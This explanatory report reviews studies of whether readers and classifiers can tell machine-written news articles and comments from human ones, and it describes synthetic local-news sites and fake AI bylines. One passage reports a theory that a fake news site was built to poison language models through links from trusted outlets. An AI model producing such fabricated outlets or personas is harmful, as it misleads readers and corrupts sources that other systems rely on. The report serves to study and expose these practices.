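Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, 2025) found readers who could tell machine-written articles from human ones. They took non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, and had a language model write a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. The readers were freelancers, who judged one article at a time and explained each decision in a paragraph. Half of the articles were human-written, so the study could also meaningfully measure false positives, the human-written articles that readers judged to be machine-written.

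In the first batch of 60 articles, some written by GPT-4o and the rest by people, four readers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 56.7 per cent of the machine-written articles. They also flagged about 52 per cent of the human-written ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Five readers who often used the models for writing or editing flagged 92.7 per cent of the machine-written articles and only about 3 per cent of the human-written ones. Nobody had trained these five or told them which answers were wrong.

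The five experts then judged four more batches, including articles by other models and articles that the researchers had altered to hide signs of machine writing. Their majority vote was wrong about one article in 300.

To find these people, Russell and colleagues began with five readers of mixed backgrounds, one of whom edited machine-written text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to that reader, and all four did well. The first expert's score is weak evidence, since the researchers classed that reader as an expert because of it. The other four scores are stronger evidence because the researchers had predicted them. The result still may not generalise far, because the sample is tiny and paid readers who must justify every verdict are likely to read more closely than people scrolling through the news.

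The task may also have been easier than spotting a typical AI-generated news site. The model had only a headline, a subtitle, the publication and a target length, so it had to make up the people and quotations. The experts often noticed that the quotations all sounded alike. A site that rewords a real report can keep the real names and quotations, which would leave an expert with fewer clues.

### How the results fit together

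| Study | Readers | Texts | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loth and colleagues, *Can Humans Tell?* | 1,054, mostly European | News fragments, about 98% machine-written | Rate the source of one text | No significant difference |
| Schlippe and colleagues | 89, of whom 56 South African | 10 true articles and 10 altered by GPT-4o | Rate the authenticity of one text | True 3.27, fake 3.37 out of 5 |
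| Russell and colleagues, non-experts | 4 | 30 human and 30 GPT-4o articles | Judge the source of one text | 57% of machine texts flagged, 52% of human texts |
| Russell and colleagues, experts | 5 | The same 60 articles | Judge the source of one text | 93% of machine texts flagged, 3% of human texts |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 language-model researchers and practitioners | Many kinds of text in 9 languages | Usually pick the human text from a pair | 80% to 100% correct on news |

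These results conflict much less than the papers' titles suggest. Russell and colleagues' non-experts were right about 52 per cent of the time overall, almost exactly the best estimate from Loth and colleagues' data. The experts were right about 95 per cent of the time, but a few such people would barely raise a group's average. If one reader in 20 were that good and the rest were guessing, the group would score only about 52 per cent.

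To find the upper limit of human ability, Wang and colleagues tested native speakers who studied or worked with language models. These readers averaged 87.6 per cent accuracy across all kinds of text. However, comparing two texts is usually easier than judging one alone, and in most of the news tests one person did all the judging. Wang and colleagues also list an earlier experiment by Chein and colleagues, in which 203 members of the public judged news by GPT-3.5 and got 57 per cent right.

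A wider review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), suggests that readers perform at about chance. It covered 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, none of them on news articles, and only two of its 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50 per cent. However, Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each one judged. In one study, two people identified machine-written application statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy, but with a sample size of two, this didn't count as clearly above chance. As with Loth and colleagues' experiment, some of the apparent failure comes from having too little data of the right kind.

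If 10 per cent of a set of articles were machine-written, and Russell and colleagues' readers performed as they did in the first batch, about 11 per cent of the articles a non-expert flagged would be machine-written, hardly better than picking at random. For an expert, the figure would be about 76 per cent. That is good enough to decide which articles to investigate, but about one in four of the expert's accusations would still be wrong.

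### What kind of experience helps

Using AI often may not be enough to make readers good at recognizing machine-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words from many genres. In each pair, one passage was the original author's continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's. How often participants used AI did not predict how well they told the two apart.

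This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but some of their non-experts also used language models, just not for writing. People may need many hours of reading and correcting machine prose to learn to recognize it, or those who do such work may already be unusually attentive to language. Russell and colleagues did not train anyone, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

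Milička and colleagues tested learning directly by showing some participants, chosen at random, the right answer after every pair. This group got 65.1 per cent right, compared with 55.4 per cent for the others, and improved as the session went on. The random assignment makes this good evidence that practice with answers helps, though 65 per cent is far below the score of Russell and colleagues' experts.

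It is less clear that familiarity with fake news helps. In *Can Humans Tell?*, participants who said they were familiar with it tended to judge the source of a text more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). *Eroding the Truth-Default* had found the same correlation, but with only 918 judgments from 154 participants. In *Interrupting the Chain*, which used 2,438 judgments, familiarity had a correlation of 0.20 with suspicion but less than 0.12 with accuracy. The later result is more believable, partly because it separates suspicion from accuracy, which are easy to confuse when nearly every text is machine-written.

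### Cues that mislead readers

Readers who did poorly in these experiments usually had reasons for their answers, but the reasons were often wrong. In Russell and colleagues' study, non-experts took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while experts looked for the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is usually true. They attributed neutral prose to AI as well, which is an especially bad rule for news because reporters are supposed to write neutrally.

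Milička and colleagues' participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. Among those who got no feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when they found the human passage easier to read. Among those who got feedback, the odds were about 3.4 times higher. The participants without feedback were wrong most often at the highest level of confidence, where they did worse than chance. Russell and colleagues' non-experts were also confident, averaging 4.03 out of 5, against 4.39 for the experts.

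People who judge authenticity have much the same trouble. In the South African experiment, participants from other countries mentioned writing quality in 22.1 per cent of their correct verdicts and 26.9 per cent of their incorrect ones, so it was a slightly misleading cue. Logical coherence was a better one, mentioned in 20.0 per cent of correct verdicts and 11.7 per cent of incorrect ones. South Africans relied more on personal knowledge of the topic, but mentioned it equally often in correct and incorrect verdicts.

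Machine-written articles do contain useful cues. In *Seeing Through AI's Lens*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2024) had four models rewrite or extend 3,000 news articles, then looked for the words that best distinguished the results from the originals. Using only ten of these words, a simple program correctly identified articles as human- or machine-written about 85 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Three of the four models were also used in Loth and colleagues' experiment. But such patterns show up in word counts across thousands of articles, so few readers would notice them.

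Good readers pick up some of these patterns anyway. Russell and colleagues' experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1 per cent of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9 per cent. One noticed that the models kept using the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3 per cent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 per cent of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since the experts relied on different clues, a majority vote could correct many of their individual mistakes.

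Their cues sometimes led them to flag a human writer who used "crucial" or "delve" as a machine, and this mistake will probably become more common if people pick up the habits of the machine prose they read.

### Haste and fatigue

Readers seem to do better when they take their time. In *Interrupting the Chain*, source judgments made within 34 seconds were right 47.8 per cent of the time, and slower ones 56.4 per cent. Loth and colleagues split the judgments at the median time, so the two halves should average to the overall rate. They average about 52 per cent, but the paper reports 58.4 per cent for machine-written texts, and the few human texts can't explain the gap. In any case, careful people may both read slowly and judge well, so making hasty readers wait might not help.

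The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Can Humans Tell?* reports that participants improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and got worse after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". In the later paper, accuracy on whether news was real or fake fell from 71.2 per cent in the first ten responses to 60.9 per cent in responses 21 to 30, while accuracy on whether a person or a machine had written it stayed at about 56 per cent. The second figure may have held steady partly because it was already close to chance.

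Participants made fewer than five judgments each on average, so few can have reached response 21. Those who did may have differed from the people who stopped early, but Loth and colleagues did not track individuals to check. Milička and colleagues found no significant decline over 20 pairs among participants without feedback. Fatigue is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that reading a lot of machine-written news tires readers.

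### Newer models and ordinary reading

All these experiments used models that are old by late 2026 standards. The newest model in Loth and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024, and the AI-run news site that launched in June 2026 already used Claude Fable 5. The experiments therefore cannot show how often ordinary readers or experts detect machine-written articles today.

An expert's ability to recognise machine-written articles can go out of date when a new model appears, and the expert may not notice. OpenAI released o1-Pro while Russell and colleagues were running their experiments, and four of their five experts continued to recognise at least 90 per cent of the machine-written articles. The fifth had been catching between 87 and 100 per cent and now caught 16.7 per cent. This reader had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used them freely.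 When the researchers altered the model's articles to hide the usual signs of machine writing, the same reader caught none.

Readers in an experiment also know to look for machine-written text. In one small study in Ramos's review, people warned that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people who weren't warned. The study tested conversation and had 21 participants in total, so the numbers may not carry over to news. But visitors to a synthetic news site rarely get such a warning, and they see the article under a masthead and a reporter's name.

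## Does the outlet itself look credible?

Readers who can't judge an article by its prose can still judge the site that published it. In one of several American studies of sites that imitate local news outlets, almost half of readers preferred the imitations to real news sites. None of these studies clearly used articles written by a language model, though. For AI-written news, the best evidence so far comes from two cases in which invented reporters fooled people who work in the media.

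### Almost half preferred the imitation

Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, led a study in which participants saw both traditional news sites and algorithmically generated ones that looked like local newspapers. Harvey's *Pink slime alert*, an article in Yale's alumni magazine, reports that 46 per cent preferred the generated sites. Some participants received a tip sheet advising them to check bylines and look for information about the site. They followed the advice, but 41 per cent of them still preferred the generated site.

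The 46 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about half of readers would have picked the imitation if they had seen no difference and chosen at random. The result suggests that the imitations were nearly as appealing as the real sites, which is still a concern, but not that they were more appealing.

Readers can also prefer a site without believing it. Harvey suggests that convenience, familiarity and agreement with readers' existing beliefs often outweighed concerns about authenticity, and that pink slime sites may appeal to people because they generally have no intrusive ads. It is unclear whether participants gave these reasons themselves. In *What is Pink Slime?*, Gallagher (2026) writes that people "often trust these fake local news sites more than real ones", which goes further than the preferences Harvey reports.

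The effect of the tip sheet is hard to interpret because Harvey doesn't give the number of participants. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the five-point drop would be about six points either way, so the tip sheet might have had no effect on preferences. With 2,000 in each group, the margin would be about three points, and the drop would probably be real but small.

Checking for bylines and reporter biographies might backfire on a synthetic news site. Many articles on older pink slime sites have no byline, so checking for one can help a reader judge the site. But the South Florida Standard had a full staff of invented reporters with biographies, and a reader who checked only for those could have ended up trusting the site more.

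Harvey writes that AI creates much of the content on such sites, but DeLuca's participants may have seen mostly older automation. Harvey mentions the Detroit City Wire, whose name resembles those of the Dallas City Wire and the Denver City Wire. Those two sites run on technology from Metric Media, which is at the core of the template-driven network of more than 1,200 sites that Bengani tracked.

### First impressions and later visits

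The Tow Center (2022) studied how readers' opinions of these sites changed over several days. In June 2021 it assigned 90 people, from 35 states and Washington, DC, to 73 sites in or linked to the Metric Media network. Most got the site covering the area closest to them. They recorded a first impression, kept a diary for five days and then gave a final opinion. The researchers told them the study was about "emerging local news websites", but did not mention that critics had accused these sites of hiding a political agenda. Most of the articles came from templates, and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

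More than a third of the participants had a positive first impression, usually because of the design. Jane, from Houston, said ads and paywalls made most local sites frustrating to use, and she found the one she viewed easy by comparison. This fits Harvey's point about ads. It is also a problem for real local papers, because the ads and paywalls that pay for their reporting make their sites less pleasant to visit.

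By the end, more than two thirds of the participants had a negative impression. The most common complaint was a lack of new and relevant articles. Brenda, from Palmdale in California, saw the same story at the top of Antelope Valley Today all week and said, "There is nothing from today." On the day former police officer Derek Chauvin was sentenced for murdering George Floyd, a Minnesota site had no report on the sentencing.

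A site's operator could fix much of this cheaply by having a language model rewrite other outlets' current stories, as Maiberg did with Prototype.Press. Such a site would probably look more credible over a week than the sites in the Tow Center's study, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with one.

Participants judged the sites' trustworthiness less harshly than their quality. A smaller majority rated the sites untrustworthy, and a very narrow majority thought the coverage fair and balanced. Bengani had guessed that the dull data stories were meant to make the partisan ones more credible, and for some readers they did. Rahim, from Laguna Beach in California, thought he might have been "bored into trusting the content". Other participants took the same stories as a sign that a robot was running the site.

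On the first day, Martin, from Indianapolis, suspected that the articles came from a spreadsheet. He was roughly right, but his suspicion did little to make him doubt their authenticity. At the end he still called them fairly trustworthy because they were full of numbers and contained little opinion. Convincing readers that software wrote an article may therefore not be enough to make them distrust it.

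Most participants did not look up who owned their site until the researchers asked them to. Many then found no information, or only a company name. None of those who had already judged their site trustworthy, fair and unbiased said that this changed their mind. Some had taken the site's own claim to be impartial at face value.

The Tow Center does not claim that its sample represents Americans in general. It chose people who were interested in local news, and it excluded sites that had published nothing in the week before the study, so the typical site in the network was even staler than the ones participants saw. Participants were also required to visit their assigned site, which none of them had come across before. *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (Local News Initiative, 2023) describes a Stanford study in which nobody in the data had read the stories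 on topics such as petrol prices and professional licences, although these made up well over half of the sites' output.

### What a local name adds

In *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, Darr (2023) tested the effect of the source's name separately from the rest of the site. Participants saw the same headline attributed to a fake local newspaper, a fake local website or a real television station. They rated the fake website and the real station equally credible, and the fake newspaper less credible. The size of these differences depended on whether participants preferred local or national news and on when they gave their ratings.

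Darr's study tested only source labels, not template stories or AI-written articles. The headline stayed the same, so the differences in ratings must come from the named source. The low rating for the newspaper is surprising, since pink slime operators put effort into looking like newspapers. Darr's result can't confirm why, but people may know which newspapers cover their area and distrust one they have never heard of, while finding an unfamiliar website normal.

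A place name seems to make an outlet look more credible. In survey experiments, Peterson, Darr and colleagues, in *Can Americans’ trust in local news be trusted?*, found that people trusted unfamiliar outlets more when the name contained a local cue. They argue that people use an outlet's local focus as a shortcut for judging its credibility. This shortcut can mislead them. In their own area, people trusted some unreliable sources that signalled a local focus more than some high-quality sources that did not.

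An operator who doesn't know the area can get the name wrong. Cora, a participant in the Tow Center's study who lived in Traverse City, called the name North Michigan News "a dead giveaway" because people there say "northern Michigan" or "Up North". Articles on AI-written sites contain similar mistakes. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, describes a London News North story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for seniors. Enfield is in north London, but the story appeared to come from a Connecticut newspaper and to be about the American town of the same name.

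A language model can easily make this kind of error because both places are called "Enfield" and the surrounding text may not make clear which one is meant. A resident would probably notice the error at once, but a reader elsewhere, or a chatbot looking for sources, might not.

### A false story about fake newspapers

On 25 June 2026, a site called The Editorial published a false story, "The Ghost Paper That Ate Alabama", under the byline Elena Marchetti. In the story, a media company buys 47 small weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaces their reporters with AI and closes the papers after readers and advertisers leave. The Editorial itself appears to have been AI-generated.

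Many people shared the story on social media, including some media writers. Ben Werdmuller, who blogs about technology and journalism, called it "horrifying" in *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* and drew lessons about what communities need when they lose a newspaper.

The story understandably convinced this audience. Werdmuller later wrote that it was decently written and "seemed to be well-cited". It also included the small, slightly sad details that a good reporter would look for. Evelyn Petty, a retired teacher in the town of Grove Hill, supposedly printed a newsletter for 73 subscribers on her home laser printer and lost money on every issue.

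The story also confirmed what journalists already feared, that owners would replace reporters with AI and ruin their papers. Its headline ended "and No One Noticed", which addressed the obvious objection that somebody would have noticed the loss of 47 newspapers.

Checking any one of the 47 papers would have raised doubts. BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026), by Tom Arenberg, who teaches news media at the University of Alabama, gives the example of the *Shelby County Reporter*, which the story listed as closed. The paper was still publishing under its usual owner, and two days after the story appeared it won a state press award for general excellence for the 20th consecutive time. Arenberg also searched for The Editorial's reporters and could not confirm any of their biographies.

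Werdmuller corrected the post after Damon Kiesow pointed out the problem, noting that some of the supposedly dead newsrooms still appeared to exist. The Editorial removed the story within days, with a note about "fabricated specifics not supported by sources", and by 9 July the whole site had disappeared.

That note suggests that the citations made the story look researched to people who didn't follow them, or who followed them without comparing the details. Nobody has tested how much the citations added to the story's credibility, and Werdmuller might have believed it without them.

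Arenberg says the company in the story does not exist, but Werdmuller identifies it as 1819 News, a real conservative outlet in Alabama. If the story did name a real company, it would have been more plausible and more damaging to that company.

We can only guess why anybody would invent this story. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked why a spam site would bother with Alabama weeklies. Werdmuller suggests in *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* that the aim was to influence language models. Most of the site's articles took a China-friendly view of subjects such as Taiwan and African countries. The stories about journalism might have been bait for links from journalists, since links from trusted sites could lead AI companies or their software to treat the rest of The Editorial as reliable.

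The plan could work in principle. Huo found that ChatGPT's answers already drew on sites posing as local news. But the theory is based on the mix of subjects, and Werdmuller concedes it may be wrong. The owner appears to be a Finnish entrepreneur working alone, who might have been running an experiment. The software may also have produced stories on many subjects, and this one happened to reach people who cared about it.

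### Borrowing a real outlet's reputation

Unlike The Editorial, which had to build its own credibility, "Margaux Blanchard", supposedly a freelance journalist, relied on the credibility of real publications. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, found that at least six outlets had published articles under this name since April 2025, including *Wired*, *Business Insider*, SFGate and the magazine *Index on Censorship*. Press Gazette, the trade publication that investigated, could not trace people quoted by name in the articles, including a 34-year-old wedding officiant in Chicago who was said to specialise in ceremonies on gaming and chat platforms.

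The persona's credentials improved over time. An editor who commented on Press Gazette's coverage had asked for samples of earlier work and received two academic papers by other people, with Blanchard's name pasted over theirs. By August, Blanchard could send editors a link to a real SFGate page. The same editor admitted that bylines in well-known publications might have fooled him. Each acceptance made the next outlet more likely to accept an article, although none had confirmed that the writer existed.

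Mashable called the *Wired* article, about couples who married inside games such as Minecraft, a "charming feature", and Fast Company also followed it up. This coverage gave their readers another reason to believe the article, although no one had checked it any further.

*Wired* had checked the story less than its readers might have assumed. Tobitt reports in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that the magazine admitted the story had neither a proper fact-check nor a final edit from a senior editor. The magazine became suspicious only when the writer could not supply the details its payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the text through two AI detectors, and both classified it as probably human-written. *Wired* concluded from the story's details and further emails with the writer that the story was an AI fabrication.

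No one has proven that a language model wrote every word of these articles. There is stronger evidence that the people in them were invented, which was the more serious problem for the outlets.

Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new publication called Dispatch, exposed the persona in August by questioning a pitch about a town that does not exist. Blanchard had offered him a report from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that was now a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi found no trace of it online. Blanchard replied that the town "doesn't advertise itself" and mentioned public records requests, but ignored Furedi's request to see them. Furedi took his doubts to Press Gazette.

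Another editor rejected a pitch and invented an example of a source that would have improved it. Blanchard replied, promising to interview that source. A language model that builds its answer from the text in front of it could easily do this, but so could a careless human fraud.

At least four editors turned the Blanchard persona down, and there may have been many more, since editors rarely announce that they ignored a bad pitch. The six acceptances show that the method can work at well-known publications, but not how often it does. It has worked since then at the Mississippi Free Press, which, according to Press Gazette, admitted to publishing an AI-written column by a fake author.

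An operator with more money can buy outlets that already have a good reputation. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes a company run by three Australian brothers that acquired dozens of legitimate news publications, then published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas. After the technology site Futurism asked about the personas, the company deleted dozens of the profiles and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It is unclear how many regular readers had noticed the change.

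### How much each part helps

The evidence is strongest for the local name, because Peterson and colleagues isolated it in experiments. It is also the feature operators have the clearest motive to use. BirminghamWatch cites a September 2025 Pew survey in which 70 per cent of Americans trusted local news organisations and 56 per cent trusted national ones. A new site can gain some of that trust by putting a town in its name.

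Layout probably matters most on a first visit, and a good layout may help mainly by not putting people off. The Tow Center's participants praised clean pages, but half of those who started with a positive impression had lost it within a week. A good first impression may still be enough for a site that gets most of its visitors from a single shared link.

A real host's reputation probably helps more than either, since it persuaded professional editors and brought readers the persona could not have reached alone. This judgment is based on a few exposed cases, however, and undetected frauds might look quite different. The evidence on citations is even more limited, consisting of one story and one blogger's explanation of why he believed it.

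An experiment could separate the effects of name, layout, citations and host by varying each one while giving readers the same AI-written article. It would need to include people who know the place in the story, because residents trust a local name but are also the most likely to notice local errors, such as a school placed in the wrong Enfield.

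## Generated reader comments: do they pass as human?

Comments make a news site look as if people read it, and generated comments like CounterCloud's can do this without persuading anyone. A visitor may assume that the site has an audience just from scrolling past a dozen commenters arguing about the council budget.

In experiments, most people have been poor at telling generated comments from human ones. Software has usually done much better, at least when researchers trained it on the right kind of comment.

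### Less to go on than an article

Comments are short, which leaves little room for a statistical pattern to appear. *XDAC* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of South Korean news comments, found an average length of 51 characters, or 11 words. GPTZero, a widely used commercial detector, needs at least 250 characters.

Comments are also informal and full of opinion, so one like "I'm sick of this mayor" gives a suspicious reader no factual claim to check. Readers can check an article's claims, as Arenberg did when he found that a supposedly closed Alabama newspaper was still publishing.

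Most comments appear in threads, where a generated reply can seem human simply because it responds to the comment above it. But a thread can also put many generated comments next to each other, which makes a shared pattern easier to notice.

### Readers looking for bots

Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, showed 1,095 people two online discussion threads each and asked them to click on the replies they thought came from a bot. Each thread had a post and its first five replies. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Participants judged 42 per cent of the replies correctly.

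That score is lower than coin tossing would give, but it mainly reflects participants' reluctance to label replies as bot-written and is weak evidence about whether they could tell bots from people. Most of the texts were probably machine-written, as in Loth and colleagues' experiment. Bots had written 2,566 of the 3,025 replies in the collection that supplied the threads, so with a similar mix, a participant who flagged nothing would have scored about 15 per cent. Most of the errors were bots that participants took for people.

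The human replies were also unusual, because they came from an earlier experiment in which 36 people played assigned personas, using descriptions written in the same way as the bots' instructions. People pretending to be somebody else may sound less natural than ordinary commenters.

Only two of the 1,095 participants classified all ten replies correctly, when random guessing would have produced about one. Fifty-four participants got all five replies right in one of their two threads, when guessing would have produced about 67. So there is no sign here of a small group of experts like the one Russell and colleagues found for articles.

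Participants also said they felt less comfortable reading replies they believed were from bots. Radivojevic and colleagues interpret this as an "uncanny valley" effect, the unease people can feel at something almost human. But participants rated their comfort after deciding which replies were from bots, so their suspicion may have caused the unease.

### Whole conversations, side by side

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment with real Reddit conversations. They kept the structure of each conversation, including who replied to whom, and had either GPT-4o or Meta's downloadable Llama 3 70B replace every comment with a new one of about the same length. Participants saw the real and generated versions side by side, with the same usernames and pictures, and tried to pick the human one.

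The 203 participants made 1,205 choices and got 61 per cent of them right, where guessing would give 50. They were right 66 per cent of the time with GPT-4o's comments and 56 per cent with Llama's. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o sounds more polished because OpenAI built it as a commercial assistant, and that Meta probably trained Llama on more social media conversations. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

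The team expected longer threads to be easier to judge, since a model has more chances to make a mistake in them. Participants saw 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments, and there was no significant overall trend. They did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but fell back close to chance with sixteen, perhaps because they stopped reading carefully. The better result with eight could easily be a fluke, since it was the only significant difference in five comparisons with single comments.

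Bouleimen and colleagues also asked participants how they had spotted the generated conversations, and analysed the answers of the 58 people who had been right at least 80 per cent of the time. Style came up in 82.5 per cent of these answers, mostly formal or unnatural wording. About a fifth mentioned that the AI users lacked personality or agreed with each other too much. Several people complained that the generated comments were too long, although the models were instructed to match the length of the human ones. Perhaps they felt long because they explained too much.

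These 58 people may not have been especially skilled, though. Each participant made about six choices, so scoring 80 per cent meant getting at least five right. If everyone had the same 61 per cent chance of choosing correctly each time, about 51 of the 203 participants would have scored that high by luck. The explanations given by the 58 may therefore be little better than anyone else's.

The Korean study tested comments under news articles, which are closer to what a fake outlet would need. Four people rated 210 comments, each shown with its article, without knowing which were generated. They judged 67.1 per cent of the generated comments to be human, compared with 72.9 per cent of the real ones. With so few raters, this difference of about six percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance.

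The raters did see differences in quality and mood, but mostly didn't use them to tell generated comments from human ones. They rated 71.3 per cent of the generated comments as fluent and natural, compared with 44.6 per cent of the human ones. They judged 77.9 per cent of the human comments to be negative, about twice the share for generated comments.

### What software picks up

In *ChatGPT as a commenter to the news*, Tseng, Verberne and van der Putten (2023) tested software on comments under ten articles from NU.nl, a major Dutch news site. They chose articles on divisive subjects, such as a possible Covid curfew and a football captain who refused to wear a rainbow armband. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,855 comments in the voices of two personas, an accountant who plays tennis and a marketing executive who does yoga.

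The team trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. It learned from the human and generated comments on nine articles and then sorted the comments on the tenth, and the team repeated this until every article had been the tenth. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate)

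The classifier's average score ranged from 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, depending on which persona the model used and how much information it received. Giving the model real comments as examples did not make its comments noticeably harder to identify.

The generated comments tended to be formal and factual, and they used a smaller vocabulary than the human ones. Tseng and colleagues divided the number of different words by the square root of twice the total number of words, to compare texts of different lengths fairly. The human comments on each article scored between 10.6 and 14.4 and the generated sets between 6.3 and 10.2, so every human set had a more varied vocabulary than any generated one.

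Part of this gap is unsurprising, because a hundred readers will use a wider vocabulary than one accountant. GPT-3.5 also wrote its comments in batches and sometimes began every comment in a batch with the same words. Both facts probably made its comments easier for the classifier to detect than those of a more careful operator or a newer model would be.

The classifier mistakenly accepted as human a generated comment in which an "avid tennis player" lamented the end of the season and misspelled the Dutch word for tennis player. It also rejected a real comment in which a reader regretted the state of the world in rather formal language and ended by worrying about their children. It would probably keep flagging a person who writes that way.

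In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, with each reply imitating a particular user. A classifier trained on equal numbers of human and generated replies was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model and platform. After the researchers tried to make the replies more human, it was still right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

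Emotion was the hardest thing to imitate. Toxicity helped distinguish human replies from generated ones on all three platforms, and differences in positive or negative emotion often remained after the improvements. Making a reply harder to detect also tended to move its meaning further from what the real user had written. Llama 3.1 70B was no more convincing than versions about a ninth of its size.

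These figures are probably better than a moderator could expect in practice. Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on replies from the same models it had to identify, while a moderator rarely knows which model an operator uses. Most of the nine models were also small, so the figures may not apply to the much stronger models available in late 2026, which could be easier or harder to catch.

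Generated comments may also be too agreeable in political arguments. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, had GPT-4 write comments for two Reddit communities from the 2016 US election, one supporting Donald Trump and the other Hillary Clinton. When the model was given an invented history of supporting the community's candidate, more than half of its comments were supportive. When the history was hostile, fewer than 30 per cent were hostile. A comment section in which nobody really disagrees might therefore deserve suspicion, although a newer or differently trained model may produce disagreement more readily.

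Cirulli and colleagues found it difficult to tell generated comments from real ones in the samples they read, but they did not test other readers. They then converted each comment into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so similar comments have similar numbers. On a map of these numbers, the real and generated comments formed clearly separate clusters.

### Why readers miss what software finds

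These results seem to conflict, because generated comments often fool people, but software can distinguish them from human comments quite well. Differences in the experiments' models, platforms and tasks explain some of the gap. Bouleimen and colleagues' participants also scored 61 per cent on pairs of conversations, which would correspond to only about 58 per cent on single conversations if readers' impressions follow a bell curve.

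The Korean study allows a closer comparison, because its human raters and software judged comments from the same collection. The raters could barely tell human comments from generated ones. The software, which Go and colleagues trained on a collection of 1.3 million human comments and a million generated ones, reached an F1 of 0.985. Evidently, people don't use information in short comments that is enough to identify many of them as human or generated.

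One reason is that a classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, while the participants in these experiments received few or none. Feedback helped readers in Milička and colleagues' study, so it might also help people recognize generated comments.

As with articles, many of the differences between generated and human comments show up only in large samples. If a thousand comments contain almost no swearing, sarcasm or anger, some of them are probably generated, but a visitor who reads five can't see that pattern.

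### One comment or twenty from the same account

An accuracy of 75 per cent, in the middle of the range that Pagan and colleagues found, is far too low to judge a single comment. Suppose the classifier flags 75 per cent of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 25 per cent of human ones. If one comment in 20 is machine-written, the precision is:

(0.75 × 0.05) ÷ (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = about 14 per cent

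About six of every seven flagged comments would be the work of real people.

Twenty comments from one account are much more informative. Suppose that a person or a machine wrote all twenty, and that a moderator flags the account if the classifier flags at least 11 of them. Suppose too that the classifier's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one of the account's comments makes a mistake on the next no more likely. The chance of flagging an account is then the sum, for every k from 11 to 20, of:

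(number of ways to choose k comments from 20) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

Here p is the chance of a flag on one comment, which is 0.75 for a machine and 0.25 for a person. The results, again with a base rate of 5 per cent, are:

| | One comment | Twenty comments from one account |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written and flagged | 75% | 98.6% |
| Human-written and flagged | 25% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 14% | 93% |

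A mediocre classifier becomes a good one only if its errors on one person's comments are independent, and they probably aren't. Someone who writes formally tends to do so in every comment, so the classifier will keep making the same mistake about that person.

A small group of such people is enough to make the rule much less precise. Suppose that 5 per cent of human commenters write in a way that gives each of their comments a 75 per cent chance of being flagged, while the average for all humans stays at 25 per cent. The moderator's rule would then flag about 5 per cent of human accounts instead of 0.4 per cent, and precision would fall from 93 per cent to about 51 per cent. About half of the flagged accounts would belong to real people, many of whom write formally or perhaps in a second language.

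A detector may also miss all twenty comments from one persona if the model imitates that persona especially well. On a fake outlet's own site, the operator can put a different name on every comment, so no account has twenty comments to examine. An investigator could pool the whole comment section instead, but this would work less well if real visitors had also commented.

### How common are machine-written comments?

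La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, looked for machine-written text in 51 large Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to a small language model. To avoid false positives, they counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99 per cent. They excluded anything under 250 tokens, which left about 9 million of 38 million comments.

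Machine-written comments were rare overall, but their share reached 8.5 per cent in a community for teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3 per cent in one for science questions that July. Discussion communities had the lowest shares, and the share in the politics community never exceeded 1.3 per cent. Comments that the detector flagged received about as many votes as human ones.

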